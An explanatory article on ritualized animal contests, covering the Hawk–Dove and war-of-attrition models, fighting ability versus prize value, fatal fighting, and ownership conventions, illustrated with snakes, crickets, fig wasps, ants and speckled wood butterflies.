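# Ritualized contests and strength assessment: how rivals settle disputes without fighting

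## What problem does a contest without fighting solve?

In the study of animal behaviour, a contest is a direct dispute between rivals over something only one of them can have, such as a mate, a territory or a meal. Some contests become fights, but in many the rivals display to each other, or push and wrestle within what look like rules, until one leaves. Biologists call these ritualized contests. Since the 1970s they have tried to explain how such restraint can last when an animal that simply attacked might win. Scholars of war ask a similar question about states.

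On 1 April 2024, two Amazonian lanceheads, which are venomous pitvipers, held a ritualized contest beside a forest trail in French Guiana. *Bimodal Copulatory Locomotion and Ritualized Male–Male Combat in the Amazonian Lancehead* (Amorim, Prémel and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the contest, which lasted about five minutes, from photographs. Both snakes (males, judging by the display) raised the front third of their bodies vertically, 10 to 20 centimetres apart, and swayed back and forth. Then they twined together, and one hooked his neck over the other's and tried to force his rival's head to the ground. The strain toppled them both. They lay apart for about ten seconds, then rose and twined again, with the first male now holding his head slightly higher. After this bout, the second male lowered his body and crawled away into a tangle of roots. The paper reports no bites.

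King cobras do the same, although they eat mostly other snakes and can clearly kill one. *Ritualistic Male–Male Combat of the Northern King Cobra (Ophiophagus hannah) in Thailand* (Bontrager, Christie and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.8-metre male and a 3.5-metre male that wrestled for at least 14 minutes without biting, after which the smaller one left.

In Science News Explores' *Fighting ‘like an animal’ may not be what you expect*, contest researcher Mark Briffa says that the "vast majority" of fights end without injury. Contests can still cause harm over a lifetime. In *The prevalence of weapon damage*, Lane and McCullough (2025) pooled records from 74 species and found damaged horns, antlers, claws or other weapons in an average of 9.4% of animals, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.5% to 20%. This is a share of animals, not fights, so it is compatible with Briffa's remark, but it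 excludes body wounds and deaths.

If either lancehead had used his fangs, the contest would have escalated, meaning it would have moved to a more demanding or dangerous stage. Who would win at that stage depends on fighting ability, or resource-holding potential (RHP), which is a rival's capacity to win an all-out fight, apart from how much it wants the prize. Resource value is what the prize is worth to a given rival, and two rivals can value the same prize differently. Either rival may also have private information, which is something it knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. An animal can "know" its condition in this sense without conscious thought, as long as the condition affects its behavior and its opponent cannot detect it.

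### From the species to the individual

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation for restraint in fights was that it protects the species, but this does not easily explain how restraint would survive. Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that animals rarely use dangerous weapons on their own kind because doing so would threaten the species' survival, and Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, took a similar view. But if every male in a population holds back, a mutant that bites wins matings from them and leaves more offspring, which inherit the habit. Any harm to the species comes later and falls on biters and non-biters alike. Selection between groups could in principle work against the biters, but only in rather special circumstances.

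George Price, an American working in London, wrote a long manuscript on the problem in the late 1960s, and the biologist John Maynard Smith refereed it for the journal *Nature*. Price put it aside. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023) in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Maynard Smith then solved the computing problems that had held Price up, extended the analysis and wrote the joint paper. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) argued in *The logic of Animal Conflict* that restraint can benefit the individual that practises it.

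Their central idea was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff, counted in offspring, to an animal that plays X against an opponent that plays Y. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J,

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first line covers a mutant that does worse against residents than residents do against each other. The second covers a mutant that does just as well against residents, so its numbers may drift upward until mutants start to meet one another.

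Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests on a computer for each pairing of five strategies. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of injuring the opponent. "Hawk", which always used dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks. "Mouse", which fled at the first sign of danger, averaged +19.5 against Hawks, so a population of Hawks could not last. "Retaliator" used harmless tactics unless attacked, and then hit back. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against each other, while a Hawk averaged −18.1 against them.

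Retaliation now looks like a weaker explanation, though. Mice also score 29.0 against both Retaliators and each other, so Retaliator does not strictly pass the second test on the paper's own numbers. In *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field's first fifty years, Leimar and McNamara (2023) note that critics soon questioned the result. They emphasize an animal's prospects beyond the present contest. A male who can expect other chances to breed has good reason to leave a fight he is losing. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony, so a queen who gives up has no other chance.

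### What fighting costs: Hawks and Doves

The trade-off is easier to see in a smaller model, the Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out. Two equal rivals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk attacks, and goes on until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if attacked. When two Hawks meet, one wins V and the other suffers an injury that costs C, with even chances, so each expects (V − C)/2. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, which leaves with nothing lost. Two Doves settle the matter by display, each winning half the time. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

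| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

A population of only Hawks or only Doves is unstable because a lone animal playing the other strategy does better than the rest. A lone Hawk earns 4 among Doves averaging 2, and a lone Dove earns 0 among Hawks averaging −3. If a fraction p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk has an expected payoff of −3p + 4(1 − p) and a Dove has one of 2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.4, which is V/C. Hawks do worse than Doves above that share and better below it, so the population returns to 40% Hawks. The same ESS can also take the form of a uniform population in which every animal attacks in 40% of its contests.

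At that point everyone averages 1.2. If rivals never fought and each had an even chance of the prize, they would average 2. The difference of 0.8 is entirely due to injuries, which settling without fighting would avoid. Both rivals play Hawk in 16% of contests (0.4 × 0.4), and each then loses an average of 5 to injury.

When C is at least as large as V, the gap is V²/2C. Deadlier weapons shrink this gap because they make Hawks rarer. If C rises to 20, Hawks fall to a fifth of the population and the gap shrinks to 0.4. The gap is largest when C equals V. Once V exceeds C, attacking is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so the population becomes all Hawk. The gap is then C/2, which shrinks as injuries get milder.

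Both rivals would gain from the peaceful rule, but that is not enough to establish it. Doves already follow such a rule, and Hawks can invade a population of them. Any rule that replaces fighting must therefore be an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) itself.

### What display costs: the war of attrition

The 2 in the Doves' corner of the table also depends on the assumption that two displaying animals can settle who gets the prize while losing almost nothing. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, asked what happens if nothing about the display reveals who would win a fight. The winner is then the animal that keeps going longer. He called these contests displays, to distinguish them from tournaments, such as the pushing matches of deer, in which strength decides the winner.

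In the game called the war of attrition, each rival has a limit m, the most time and energy it will spend before giving up. Both keep spending until the one with the lower limit stops. If the limits are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ the larger, the first animal wins a resource worth V and spends only m₂, which is less than its own limit. It therefore gets V − m₂, and the second animal gets −m₂.

No fixed limit can be stable. If every animal gives up at the same limit, m, a mutant that holds on slightly longer wins every contest. The limit can't keep rising either, because once m exceeds half the value of the resource, V/2, the residents' average gain is negative, and a mutant that leaves at once and gets 0 does better.

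An unpredictable limit can be stable. Suppose opponents give up at a constant rate h per unit of cost. An animal that holds on for a further small cost δ then wins the prize, worth V, with probability hδ, so its expected gain is hδV. It does equally well by staying or leaving when hδV = δ, or h = 1/V. A constant rate of giving up produces an exponential distribution of limits, with density (1/V)e^(−x/V) and mean V. Maynard Smith showed that this mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), because its payoff against a mutant with any fixed limit is higher than the mutant's payoff against its own kind.

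On average, the two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Leaving at once yields 0, and at the ESS every other limit must yield the same, so the average payoff is 0. With V = 4, each animal's limit averages 4, but the contest stops when the first one quits, so each spends an average of 2 for an even chance at a prize worth 4. In about one contest in seven, even the winner spends more than it gains.

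Maynard Smith explained that V measures the difference between winning and losing. For two birds disputing a territory, it is the breeding success the better site offers beyond what the loser can expect elsewhere. An average payoff of 0 means that the birds do no better than if both had gone to the poorer site. This is wasteful, but it does not mean that the animals starve by spending as much energy on every meal as it contains.

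If Doves in the Hawk–Dove table fight wars of attrition with each other, displaying loses its advantage, because a Dove then expects 0 against another Dove, just as it does against a Hawk. With V = 4 and C = 10, Hawks now settle at four-sevenths of the population, and the average payoff drops from 1.2 to 0. A ritual that carries no information about the rivals leaves them no better off on average, because they lose time and energy instead of being wounded.

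If declaring takes no effort, rivals can't avoid a long display by declaring at the outset how long they will last, because every animal would do best to declare that it will go on for ever. Maynard Smith found no advantage even in a truthful declaration. An opponent can outlast anyone who announces a limit below V, and can ignore a higher limit and play the usual mixed strategy. He therefore expected animals to display at constant intensity, without signalling when they will stop. He thought this fitted rather well with the one relevant study he knew, M. J. A. Simpson's 1968 work on Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied greatly in length and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

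Later work on the same fish fits a pure war of attrition less neatly. In *Complex strategies*, Kareklas, Kunc and Arnott (2022) staged 120 contests and found that fish usually displayed frontally, then side-on, then attacked, though the fish under study attacked in only 36 contests. The fish also retreated more from relatively bigger opponents and changed their behaviour in response to what the opponent did, whereas a pure war of attrition would give them nothing to respond to.

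### Differences that could decide a contest

Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings facing a war of attrition would toss a coin and let the loser leave at once. With V = 4, each would expect 2, the same as under the rule that avoids every fight. Animals can't toss a coin, but rivals can use any difference between them that both can perceive. If this difference defines two positions, A and B, and each animal is in each position equally often, one possible rule is to hold out past V when in A and leave immediately when in B. When all the animals follow this rule, each expects V/2. A mutant that ignores the positions and always holds out to some limit m below its opponents' gets only V/2 − m/2. The rule is an ESS, and so is the reverse rule, in which B stays and A leaves.

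Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished three kinds of difference, or asymmetry, that could settle a contest without a fight. The first is in payoff. An animal that has explored a territory, settled its boundaries and built a nest there loses more by leaving than a newcomer does. The second is in fighting ability, which may come from size, weapons or a better position when the rivals meet. The third kind, which they called uncorrelated, affects neither the stakes nor the likely result of a fight. They could offer no pure example, since almost any real difference has some effect on one or the other, but being first to arrive comes close. This third kind shows that a difference can settle a contest even if it has little to do with what the rivals stand to gain or which would win. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) described the result as almost as if animals could toss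 a coin.

This depends on what the rivals can perceive. If two animals differ in size but neither can tell, the difference may decide who wins a fight but cannot help them avoid one. Rivals can settle a contest using a cue they both read accurately, even if it poorly predicts who would win a fight. Misreading a cue is more dangerous, because each rival may judge itself the larger, and then neither leaves.

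## Does the stronger rival win, or the one that wants the prize more?

Body size is an obvious cue for rivals to compare, and larger animals tend to win, but they still lose many contests. In 1974 Geoff Parker argued that when an animal should give up depends on its fighting ability, which he called resource holding power, and on what it stands to gain or lose.

The division matters because most contests end when one rival gives up. In Parker's account, an animal should give up once its chance of winning an all-out fight falls below a break-even level, which depends on the stakes. Suppose an animal would win with probability p, the prize is worth V to it, and losing means an injury that does it harm C. Against an opponent that is certain to attack, it gains pV − (1 − p)C on average by fighting and 0 by leaving. The animal should therefore fight only if p is above C/(V + C).

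With C = 10, an animal that values the prize at 4 needs a 71% chance of winning for a fight to be worthwhile, while one that values it at 20 needs only 33%. If the first animal would win 60% of all-out fights against the second, it should still leave. The weaker animal then gets the prize, so an observer who judged strength by counting wins would rank the two in the wrong order.

Parker also predicted that if fighting ability is the main difference between rivals, only closely matched ones should escalate. When badly matched rivals fight hard, either they have misjudged each other or they differ in something besides strength.

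### What makes up fighting ability

Palaoro and Briffa (2016), in *Weaponry and defenses in fighting animals*, divide fighting ability into offensive traits, which inflict damage, and defensive traits, such as stamina and the capacity to endure damage. Allen and Krofel (2017), in *Resource Holding Potential*, add experience and, in social species, the number of animals on each side. Larger groups won more often than expected by chance in 25 of the 33 studies reviewed in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*.

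Skill also matters, at least in hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and fight over them. The attacker raps its shell against the defender's, then tries to pull the defender out. Lane and Briffa (2020), in *The role of spatial accuracy and precision in hermit crab contests*, coated attackers' shells with blue grease pencil so that their blows left marks. Successful attackers landed a larger share of their blows on one broad area beside the shell's opening. Finer aim within that area made no detectable difference. Crabs with better aim also tended to rap more times per bout, so skill is hard to separate from vigour. The comparison is also limited because only 14 attackers failed, while 80 succeeded.

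How much a weapon's size matters depends on how the animal uses it. Palaoro and Cardoso Peixoto (2022), in *The hidden links between animal weapons, fighting style, and their effect on contest success*, combined 107 measurements of the difference between winners and losers in 52 species. The differences were greater in species that push or lift with their weapons than in those that strike, pierce, pull or squeeze. Length and similar measures separated winners from losers better than measures of a weapon's performance did, although the performance data came mostly from crustaceans, lizards and snakes.

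No single trait perfectly predicts the winner. *Human Male Body Size Predicts Increased Knockout Power* reports that the heavier person won 33 of 44 fights. In *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008) found that the male with the wider head, their measure of body size, won 14 of 18 fights in one species but 21 of 36 in the other, not much better than chance.

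Field crickets fit Parker's prediction poorly. Hofmann and Schildberger (2001), in *Assessment of strength and willingness to fight during aggressive encounters in crickets*, paired males of similar age in a small sand-covered arena. The heavier male won about 70% of contests, and his chances levelled off there even when the weight gap was large. Contests between badly matched males also lasted as long and escalated as far as those between well-matched males. Hofmann and Schildberger suggest that a strong willingness to fight can make up for a lack of strength. However, they reached this explanation partly by ruling out others, and weight may not reflect other parts of fighting ability, such as skill.

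### Weighing strength against value

In a war of attrition, the rival that holds out longer wins. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, let rivals differ in both V, the value of the prize, and K, the cost of each further minute of contest. A weaker animal has a higher K if it tires sooner or suffers more damage per minute. V/K is therefore the number of minutes until an animal's costs equal the value of the prize. Under their rule, the rival with the higher V/K stays and its opponent retreats.

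Suppose the prize is worth 18 to a weak male who loses 3 for each minute he competes. His losses would equal the prize's value after 18/3, or 6, minutes. His stronger opponent loses only 2 a minute but values the prize at 10, so he would reach that point after 5 minutes and should leave first. If the prize were worth 10 to both, the weaker male would reach that point after only 3⅓ minutes and would leave first.

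The opposite rule, under which the male with the lower ratio stays, can also be stable in theory. Maynard Smith and Parker called such rules "paradoxical" and doubted they would occur in nature. When rivals differ only in how much the prize is worth to them, a population that starts by ignoring this difference evolves toward the common-sense rule rather than the paradoxical one.

Parker and Rubenstein gave a further reason, which the same numbers illustrate. To deter an opponent who can stay 6 minutes before losing more than the prize is worth to him, the stronger male must be prepared to stay longer, even though he would lose more than 12 for a prize worth 10. As long as opponents always leave at once, he never has to do it, so selection does not act on how long he would last. But occasionally an animal stays by mistake. Parker and Rubenstein found that these rare contests let selection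 adjust the animals' persistence until only the common-sense rule is stable.

This works only if animals can judge the two ratios. When the ratios are close, selection for judging them more accurately is weak, and rivals may instead let the owner win if owners usually have the higher ratio.

### Do animals fight harder for a more valuable prize?

Struggles between male dung flies show that the value of the prize affects who wins, but also that this effect is hard to judge. A male guards his mate while she lays her eggs, and another male sometimes grabs her, starting a struggle. In Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker's *Dung fly struggles* (1981), the attacker was almost always the larger male, yet he took the female in only 20–25% of struggles. The guarding male may benefit from already having hold of her, but he also has more to gain on average.

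The prize is mainly the eggs the female has yet to lay. Owners persisted longer when they had been guarding for only a short time and most of the eggs were still to come. They probably can't detect the eggs directly, but time spent guarding is a reasonable guide to how many are left. Attackers lack this guide, and their persistence did not vary with the number of eggs left. Owners that have guarded for a long time may instead give up sooner because they are tired, which would raise their K rather than lower their V.

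Experimenters can change the value of a prize directly. This is easy with hermit crabs because each crab has an ideal shell weight for its size. Lane and Briffa put the larger crab of each pair into a shell of 60% of its ideal weight and gave the smaller crab a shell of the larger one's ideal weight. Of 124 pairs, 94 fought, and the attacker won the shell in 80 of those fights. This set-up cannot show how much the poor shell contributed to these results, because every attacker had one and was also the larger crab.

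Other attempts to make a prize more valuable have not made rivals more aggressive. In *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, half of the nest-holding male desert gobies, a small fish, spent two days in view of females ready to mate. They courted the females but were no more aggressive toward an intruder than the other males were. *Behavioral dominance interactions between two species of burying beetles* reports that the beetles, which compete for carcasses, were no more aggressive over larger ones. Value may matter less in these species, or the animals may not have seen the prize as more valuable.

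### Can a rival tell how much its opponent wants the prize?

Private information about value, like the information the dung fly attacker lacks, can cause a fight that full knowledge would prevent. Suppose the stronger male in the V/K example can see that his opponent is weaker but doesn't know that the opponent values the prize at 18. If he assumes it is worth 10 to both of them, he will expect his opponent to last 3⅓ minutes against his own 5, and will stay. The weaker male is willing to last 6 minutes, so he stays too.

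Crickets may show their motivation by how fast they lash each other with their antennae at the start of a contest. Hofmann and Schildberger measured the lashing rate in six filmed contests. Contests escalated when the two males lashed at similar rates. In those that ended early, the winner's top rate averaged 1.75 times the loser's. A male's rate also varied from one contest to the next, which suggests that it reflects his current willingness to fight more than his strength. But six contests are very few, and lashing takes so little effort that an unwilling male might be able to bluff.

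### When retreat is worth nothing

A loser that retreats may be able to breed later, but sometimes that chance is too small to matter. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, modelled fights in which rivals gradually learn which of them is stronger, until one gives up or dies. They found that the balance between the value of the prize (V) and the value of an animal's future outside the contest (V₀) strongly influences whether fights become fatal.

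A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the loser of a fight always dies, while the winner gets a prize worth V and keeps its future, worth V₀. An animal with probability p of winning expects p(V + V₀) from fighting and V₀ from leaving, so it should leave if p is below V₀/(V + V₀). If its future is worth nine times as much as the prize, it should fight only if it is at least 90% sure of winning. If the two are worth the same, it needs at least a 50% chance. An animal with no future does better by fighting even if it knows it will probably lose, so assessment cannot prevent the fight.

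*Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* (Cronin and Monnin, 2010) gives Enquist and Leimar's condition for fatal fighting as V₀/V < 1 − r, where V₀ is the value of future reproduction, V is the value of the prize, and r is the relatedness of the rivals. For unrelated rivals, future reproduction must be worth less than the prize. For full brothers in most animals, r is 0.5, so it must be worth less than half as much as the prize. The word "desperado" comes from *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987), which points out that how much an animal is harmed by losing a fight depends on the future reproduction it gives up, so an animal with poor prospects has little reason to respect a rule that makes it lose.

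Fig wasps are a standard example of dangerous fighting. In the two species that Moore and colleagues watched in Australia, wingless males hatch inside a fig, mate there and rarely leave, so nearly all their chances to breed are in one place. They fight with their jaws and can sever a rival's limbs or head. In one species, *Sycoscapter* sp. A, 13 of 18 losers were injured, but no winners were. Males of this species did not appear to assess each other before or during fights.

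Even so, the males did not always fight to the death. Fights lasted an average of 27 seconds, and a losing male usually retreated once the fight's toll on him reached a limit, which was higher for larger males. Only 5 of the 18 fights were over an identifiable chance to mate. A loser who could still walk might therefore find another female in the same fig, so he still had something to gain by surviving.

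In the other species, *Philotrypesis* sp. B, males do seem to assess their rivals, but they use the information to choose whom to attack. Fighting males were less evenly matched than random pairs from the same fig, and Moore and colleagues concluded that strong males attack weaker ones to eliminate competitors. *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus* reports that fights were also more common between unequal males in a wasp that develops inside other insects' eggs. If a stronger animal gains by eliminating a weaker one, better assessment can lead to more fighting.

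Some animals yield without a fight even when yielding means death. When a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, it rears a few sisters to replace her. The first-born usually takes over, and the workers kill the others, which do not resist her. Cronin and Monnin explain this by relatedness. Full sisters in this species have r = 0.75, so a queen that yields still gains 0.75V through her sister. If she fights with even chances and one of them survives, she can expect the average of V and 0.75V, or 0.875V. If d is the chance that both die, fighting is better only when 0.875(1 − d) is more than 0.75, so d must be below one in seven.

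Later-born ant queens yielded even when experimenters had removed one of the first-born's mandibles, although Cronin and Monnin's model predicts a fight against such a weak rival if the mismatch makes it unlikely that both will die. Cronin and Monnin suggest that these queens may never have evolved the ability to assess each other, because sisters usually differ so little in strength.

### Why a weaker animal might attack first

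Small males sometimes start contests that they will probably lose. Morrell, Lindström and Ruxton (2005), in *Why are small males aggressive?*, showed with a game-theoretical model that small males need not be desperate or overestimate their chances to do this. Even a small male who judges his chances accurately should be as aggressive as a larger male if his chance of winning is just under half and resources are scarce, or the disputed one is of fairly low value.

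If resources are plentiful, the smaller male may do best by being more aggressive than his larger rival. The larger male would probably win a fight, but he can avoid the risk and effort by taking an uncontested resource elsewhere. The smaller male can then get the prize by attacking, as long as he has some chance of winning and his opponent has a better option elsewhere.

Smaller desert gobies did attack intruders sooner and more intensely, and body size accounted for 28% of the variation in the number of attacks. But males in the model judge their chances against each opponent, whereas the gobies' aggression did not depend on the intruder's size. *A high aggression strategy for smaller males* instead suggests that small males follow a fixed strategy of attacking before an intruder can assess them or the nest. This would benefit them only if intruders are more likely to flee than to fight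 back.

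## Why do owners usually keep what they hold?

An animal that already holds a territory, a nest or a mate usually keeps it when a newcomer arrives. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists examples from sea urchins to mammals. Many of these owners may be stronger than the intruders or have more to lose. But ownership could also settle a contest between two otherwise equal animals, through an ownership convention in which the owner keeps the prize and the newcomer withdraws.

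### The Bourgeois strategy and its mirror image

In the Hawk–Dove game, Hawks attack, while Doves display and retreat if attacked. The "Bourgeois" strategy is to play Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. Suppose again that the prize is worth V = 4 and an injury costs C = 10, and that each animal is the owner in half of its contests.

Two Bourgeois animals never fight. The owner gets 4 and the intruder gets 0, so each averages 2 across the two roles. A mutant Hawk also gets 4 as an owner, but it averages −3 as an intruder because the owner fights back. Its overall average is 0.5. A mutant Dove gets 0 as an intruder. As an owner it averages 2, because both it and the Bourgeois intruder display and each wins half the time. Its overall average is 1. A payoff table from the University of Maryland gives the general formulas as V/2 for Bourgeois, 3V/4 − C/4 for Hawk and V/4 for Dove.

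Neither mutant can spread, so Bourgeois is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Bourgeois animals average 2, as rivals would if they never fought, whereas animals in the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves average 1.2. Bourgeois can also invade that mixture. While Bourgeois animals are rare, they earn about 1.2 like everyone else, because they mostly meet Hawks and Doves. But they earn 2 when they meet each other, while an animal that attacks in 40% of its contests earns 0.8 against them.

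The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule, "anti-Bourgeois", under which intruders attack and owners give way. These are the payoffs to the animal named on the left:

| | against Bourgeois | against anti-Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 2 |

Whichever rule is common, an animal that follows the opposite rule does worst of all, because it fights whenever it is in one role and gains only half the prize on average in the other. The game itself does not favour owners over intruders.

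In nature, the reverse rule is extremely rare. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two reported cases, captive goldeye (a freshwater fish) and the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas*. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes these tiny spiders, which live on the undersides of rocks. A disturbed spider may run into another's hiding place, and the resident then leaves to look for a new one, sometimes displacing a third spider. In the article's model, this behaviour can be stable if animals are likely to survive a search for another site and owners have little advantage in a fight, though nobody had measured that advantage in the spider.

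A third candidate, the parasitoid wasp *Goniozus legneri*, is less odd than it first seemed. Females compete for the hosts on which their young develop, and intruders had appeared to win paradoxically. In *The elusive paradox*, Bentley, Hull and colleagues (2009) found that body size and the host's value to each female influenced the outcome, generally as common sense suggests.

Maynard Smith argued that the rule that owners always give way is rare because animals following it would keep displacing each other and have no time to breed. The simple game leaves out this problem because it doesn't include what happens after each contest.

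### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known evidence for a pure convention came from Nick Davies, who watched speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. When another male comes down from the canopy, the two spiral upward for a few seconds, then the intruder leaves.

Davies described the experiments in an interview with Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. He first netted owners to see whether other males wanted their places. Newcomers settled in every vacated sunspot and defended it. Davies then released each original owner, and the newcomer won every time, even though the original owner might have held the sunspot for hours and the newcomer for only a few minutes. His earlier work on birds had led him to expect the original owners to win.

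In another experiment, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. He remembers managing it only five times. When the males met, they fought much harder than usual. The Bourgeois strategy predicts this if each male has reason to act as the owner, because both then play Hawk. Davies did not record which male won.

One objection is that netting a male left him at a disadvantage. Davies released some owners into empty sunspots, and they quickly settled there again. This shows that captured males still wanted a territory and could occupy one, but not that they could win a contest. Some later researchers proposed that the warmer male wins, and that a netted male cools while his replacement basks. Davies had thought this unlikely because males in the canopy are in warm sunshine too.

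Other researchers then got different results from the same species. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) reports filmed encounters that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, far longer than the brief flights Davies saw. Leimar and McNamara review field observations in which an owner that had left for a while typically won his sunspot back from the male that had moved in.

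In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) ran experiments on two populations of speckled wood butterflies and rejected both the convention and temperature explanations. They suggest that the more aggressive males end up as residents, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. Motivation also matters. In an outdoor cage experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win.

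Researchers have had trouble finding the physical trait that makes a speckled wood butterfly a good fighter. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that more active males were more likely to win, while age and body measurements had little influence. The colour of the ink that experimenters use to mark the males may also affect who wins. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* cites a finding that males marked with a red spot won more often than those marked with a green one. Davies had used several colours and never checked whether they affected the results.

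The butterflies may not know they are in a contest. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, points out that they have no weapons and may be unable to tell a flying male from a flying female. On his account, each male chases the other in case it is a receptive female, and the first to give up leaves the sunspot to the other. If so, neither a convention nor a comparison of strength explains the behaviour, though the chase still decides who gets the territory.

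Davies now thinks he accepted the convention too quickly. Vacancies came up often that summer, and most of his canopy males eventually got a sunspot, so an intruder had little reason to fight for one. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, did find that males holding the only sunspot in a large enclosure mated about twice as often as males without one. But an intruder's incentive to fight depends on how much it gains by winning a sunspot now instead of waiting for the next.

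### Stronger, keener or better informed

Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners win mainly because they are better fighters or value the prize more. Owners can be better fighters because strong animals are more likely to win a territory and keep it. Holding a territory can also improve an animal's chances directly, for example by giving it a good defensive position inside a burrow.

A study of great tits provides evidence for the second explanation. For *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs (1982) removed resident pairs and released them after replacement pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. If birds simply deferred to the current occupant, the replacements would have had the advantage at once. The increase over time suggests that a territory becomes more valuable to birds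 as they get to know it. Fighting was fiercest when the replacements had been there for an intermediate length of time, possibly because the two pairs then valued the territory about equally.

This kind of learning could be less useful to speckled woods. Their sunspots move across the woodland floor with the sun, so a male never gets to know one fixed place. Davies suggested that this might explain why a few minutes of occupancy had been enough.

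*The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports that small resident males of an Australian lizard, *Ctenophorus decresii*, were more likely to win than larger intruders. The experimenters controlled for diet and body temperature, and their design ruled out the possibility that residents were naturally superior. When neither lizard was a resident, the larger one won more often. Contests often escalated to wrestling, which counts against a convention that intruders give way to owners without a fight. The residents may have won because they knew the territory better or had more to lose.

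An owner may also know what its site is worth when an intruder does not. The owner can then give up a poor site easily and hold out for a good one, so the intruder will win more often at poor sites. This lowers the average value of a challenge, even if the owner is no stronger and an average site is worth the same to both.

### How earlier contests make owners stronger

In Kokko and colleagues' model, ownership and fighting ability can become linked without any animal judging another's strength. Owners breed, but "floaters", which have no territory, do not. When an owner dies of causes other than fighting, the nearest floater takes the vacancy. A floater may also come across an occupied territory. If it challenges the owner and the owner defends, they fight, and the loser may die. Natural selection determines how often each side is willing to fight.

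The simple game fixes the value of a territory in advance, but here that value depends on what the rest of the population does. Suppose that owners and floaters both die of other causes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, that each floater visits ten occupied territories in that time, and that half of all losers die. If nobody fights, there is one floater per territory. If everyone fights, there is only one floater for every 11 territories, so each surviving floater finds vacancies 11 times as often. This makes waiting a better option, which limits how aggressive floaters become. Having fewer floaters also makes a territory more secure for its owner, and so more worth defending.

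Kokko and colleagues first modelled animals with equal fighting ability, starting with a population in which everyone fought. They tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and encounter rates. Floaters evolved to respect ownership always or some of the time in 592 of these, and everyone went on fighting in 398. Owners evolved to give way in only 10, where their death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters. These counts depend on the ranges from which the combinations were drawn, so they do not estimate how common each outcome is in nature.

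In this model, the reverse rule can be stable once a population has adopted it, even though animals keep displacing one another, so Maynard Smith's objection does not rule it out. The model does explain why a population that starts out fighting is unlikely to adopt the rule.

Kokko and colleagues then assumed that half of all animals are born strong and that a strong animal always beats a weak one. Weak owners tended to lose their territories, and in one example 94% of owners ended up strong, compared with 48% of floaters. Floaters could not see how strong an owner was, but ownership had become a rough guide to strength, so selection made them more cautious. They challenged in about 23% of encounters, down from 40% when all animals were equally strong. The difference in strength therefore reinforced a respect for ownership that had already evolved without it.

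### Telling a convention from hidden strength

So even when owners are stronger, intruders may withdraw for another reason. A perfect record for owners does not prove that a convention decides the outcome, either. In the dragonfly *Macrothemis imitans*, residents won every dispute, and *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans* reports that no measured physical trait predicted which males would be residents. This looks like a convention, but the residents could have differed in a trait nobody measured.

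A better test has the same two animals meet in both roles. Under a pure convention, the winner should change as soon as the roles do, however long each has held the territory. Intruders should withdraw even from owners they would beat, and hard fights should happen mainly when both animals have reason to act as the owner. Davies's original results matched most of these predictions, but later work on his species shows the risk of relying on one set of removals. The experimenter also needs to rule out effects of capture and of the territory itself, such as its warmth.

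Kokko and colleagues add that researchers should record whether intruders challenge at all, as well as who wins. In one outcome of their model, intruders always challenge, but owners win most fights because strong animals have accumulated among them. Someone who recorded only the winners would wrongly conclude that intruders respect ownership. Kokko and colleagues think this could account for Kemp and Wiklund's results, since the butterflies in those experiments always started contests immediately.

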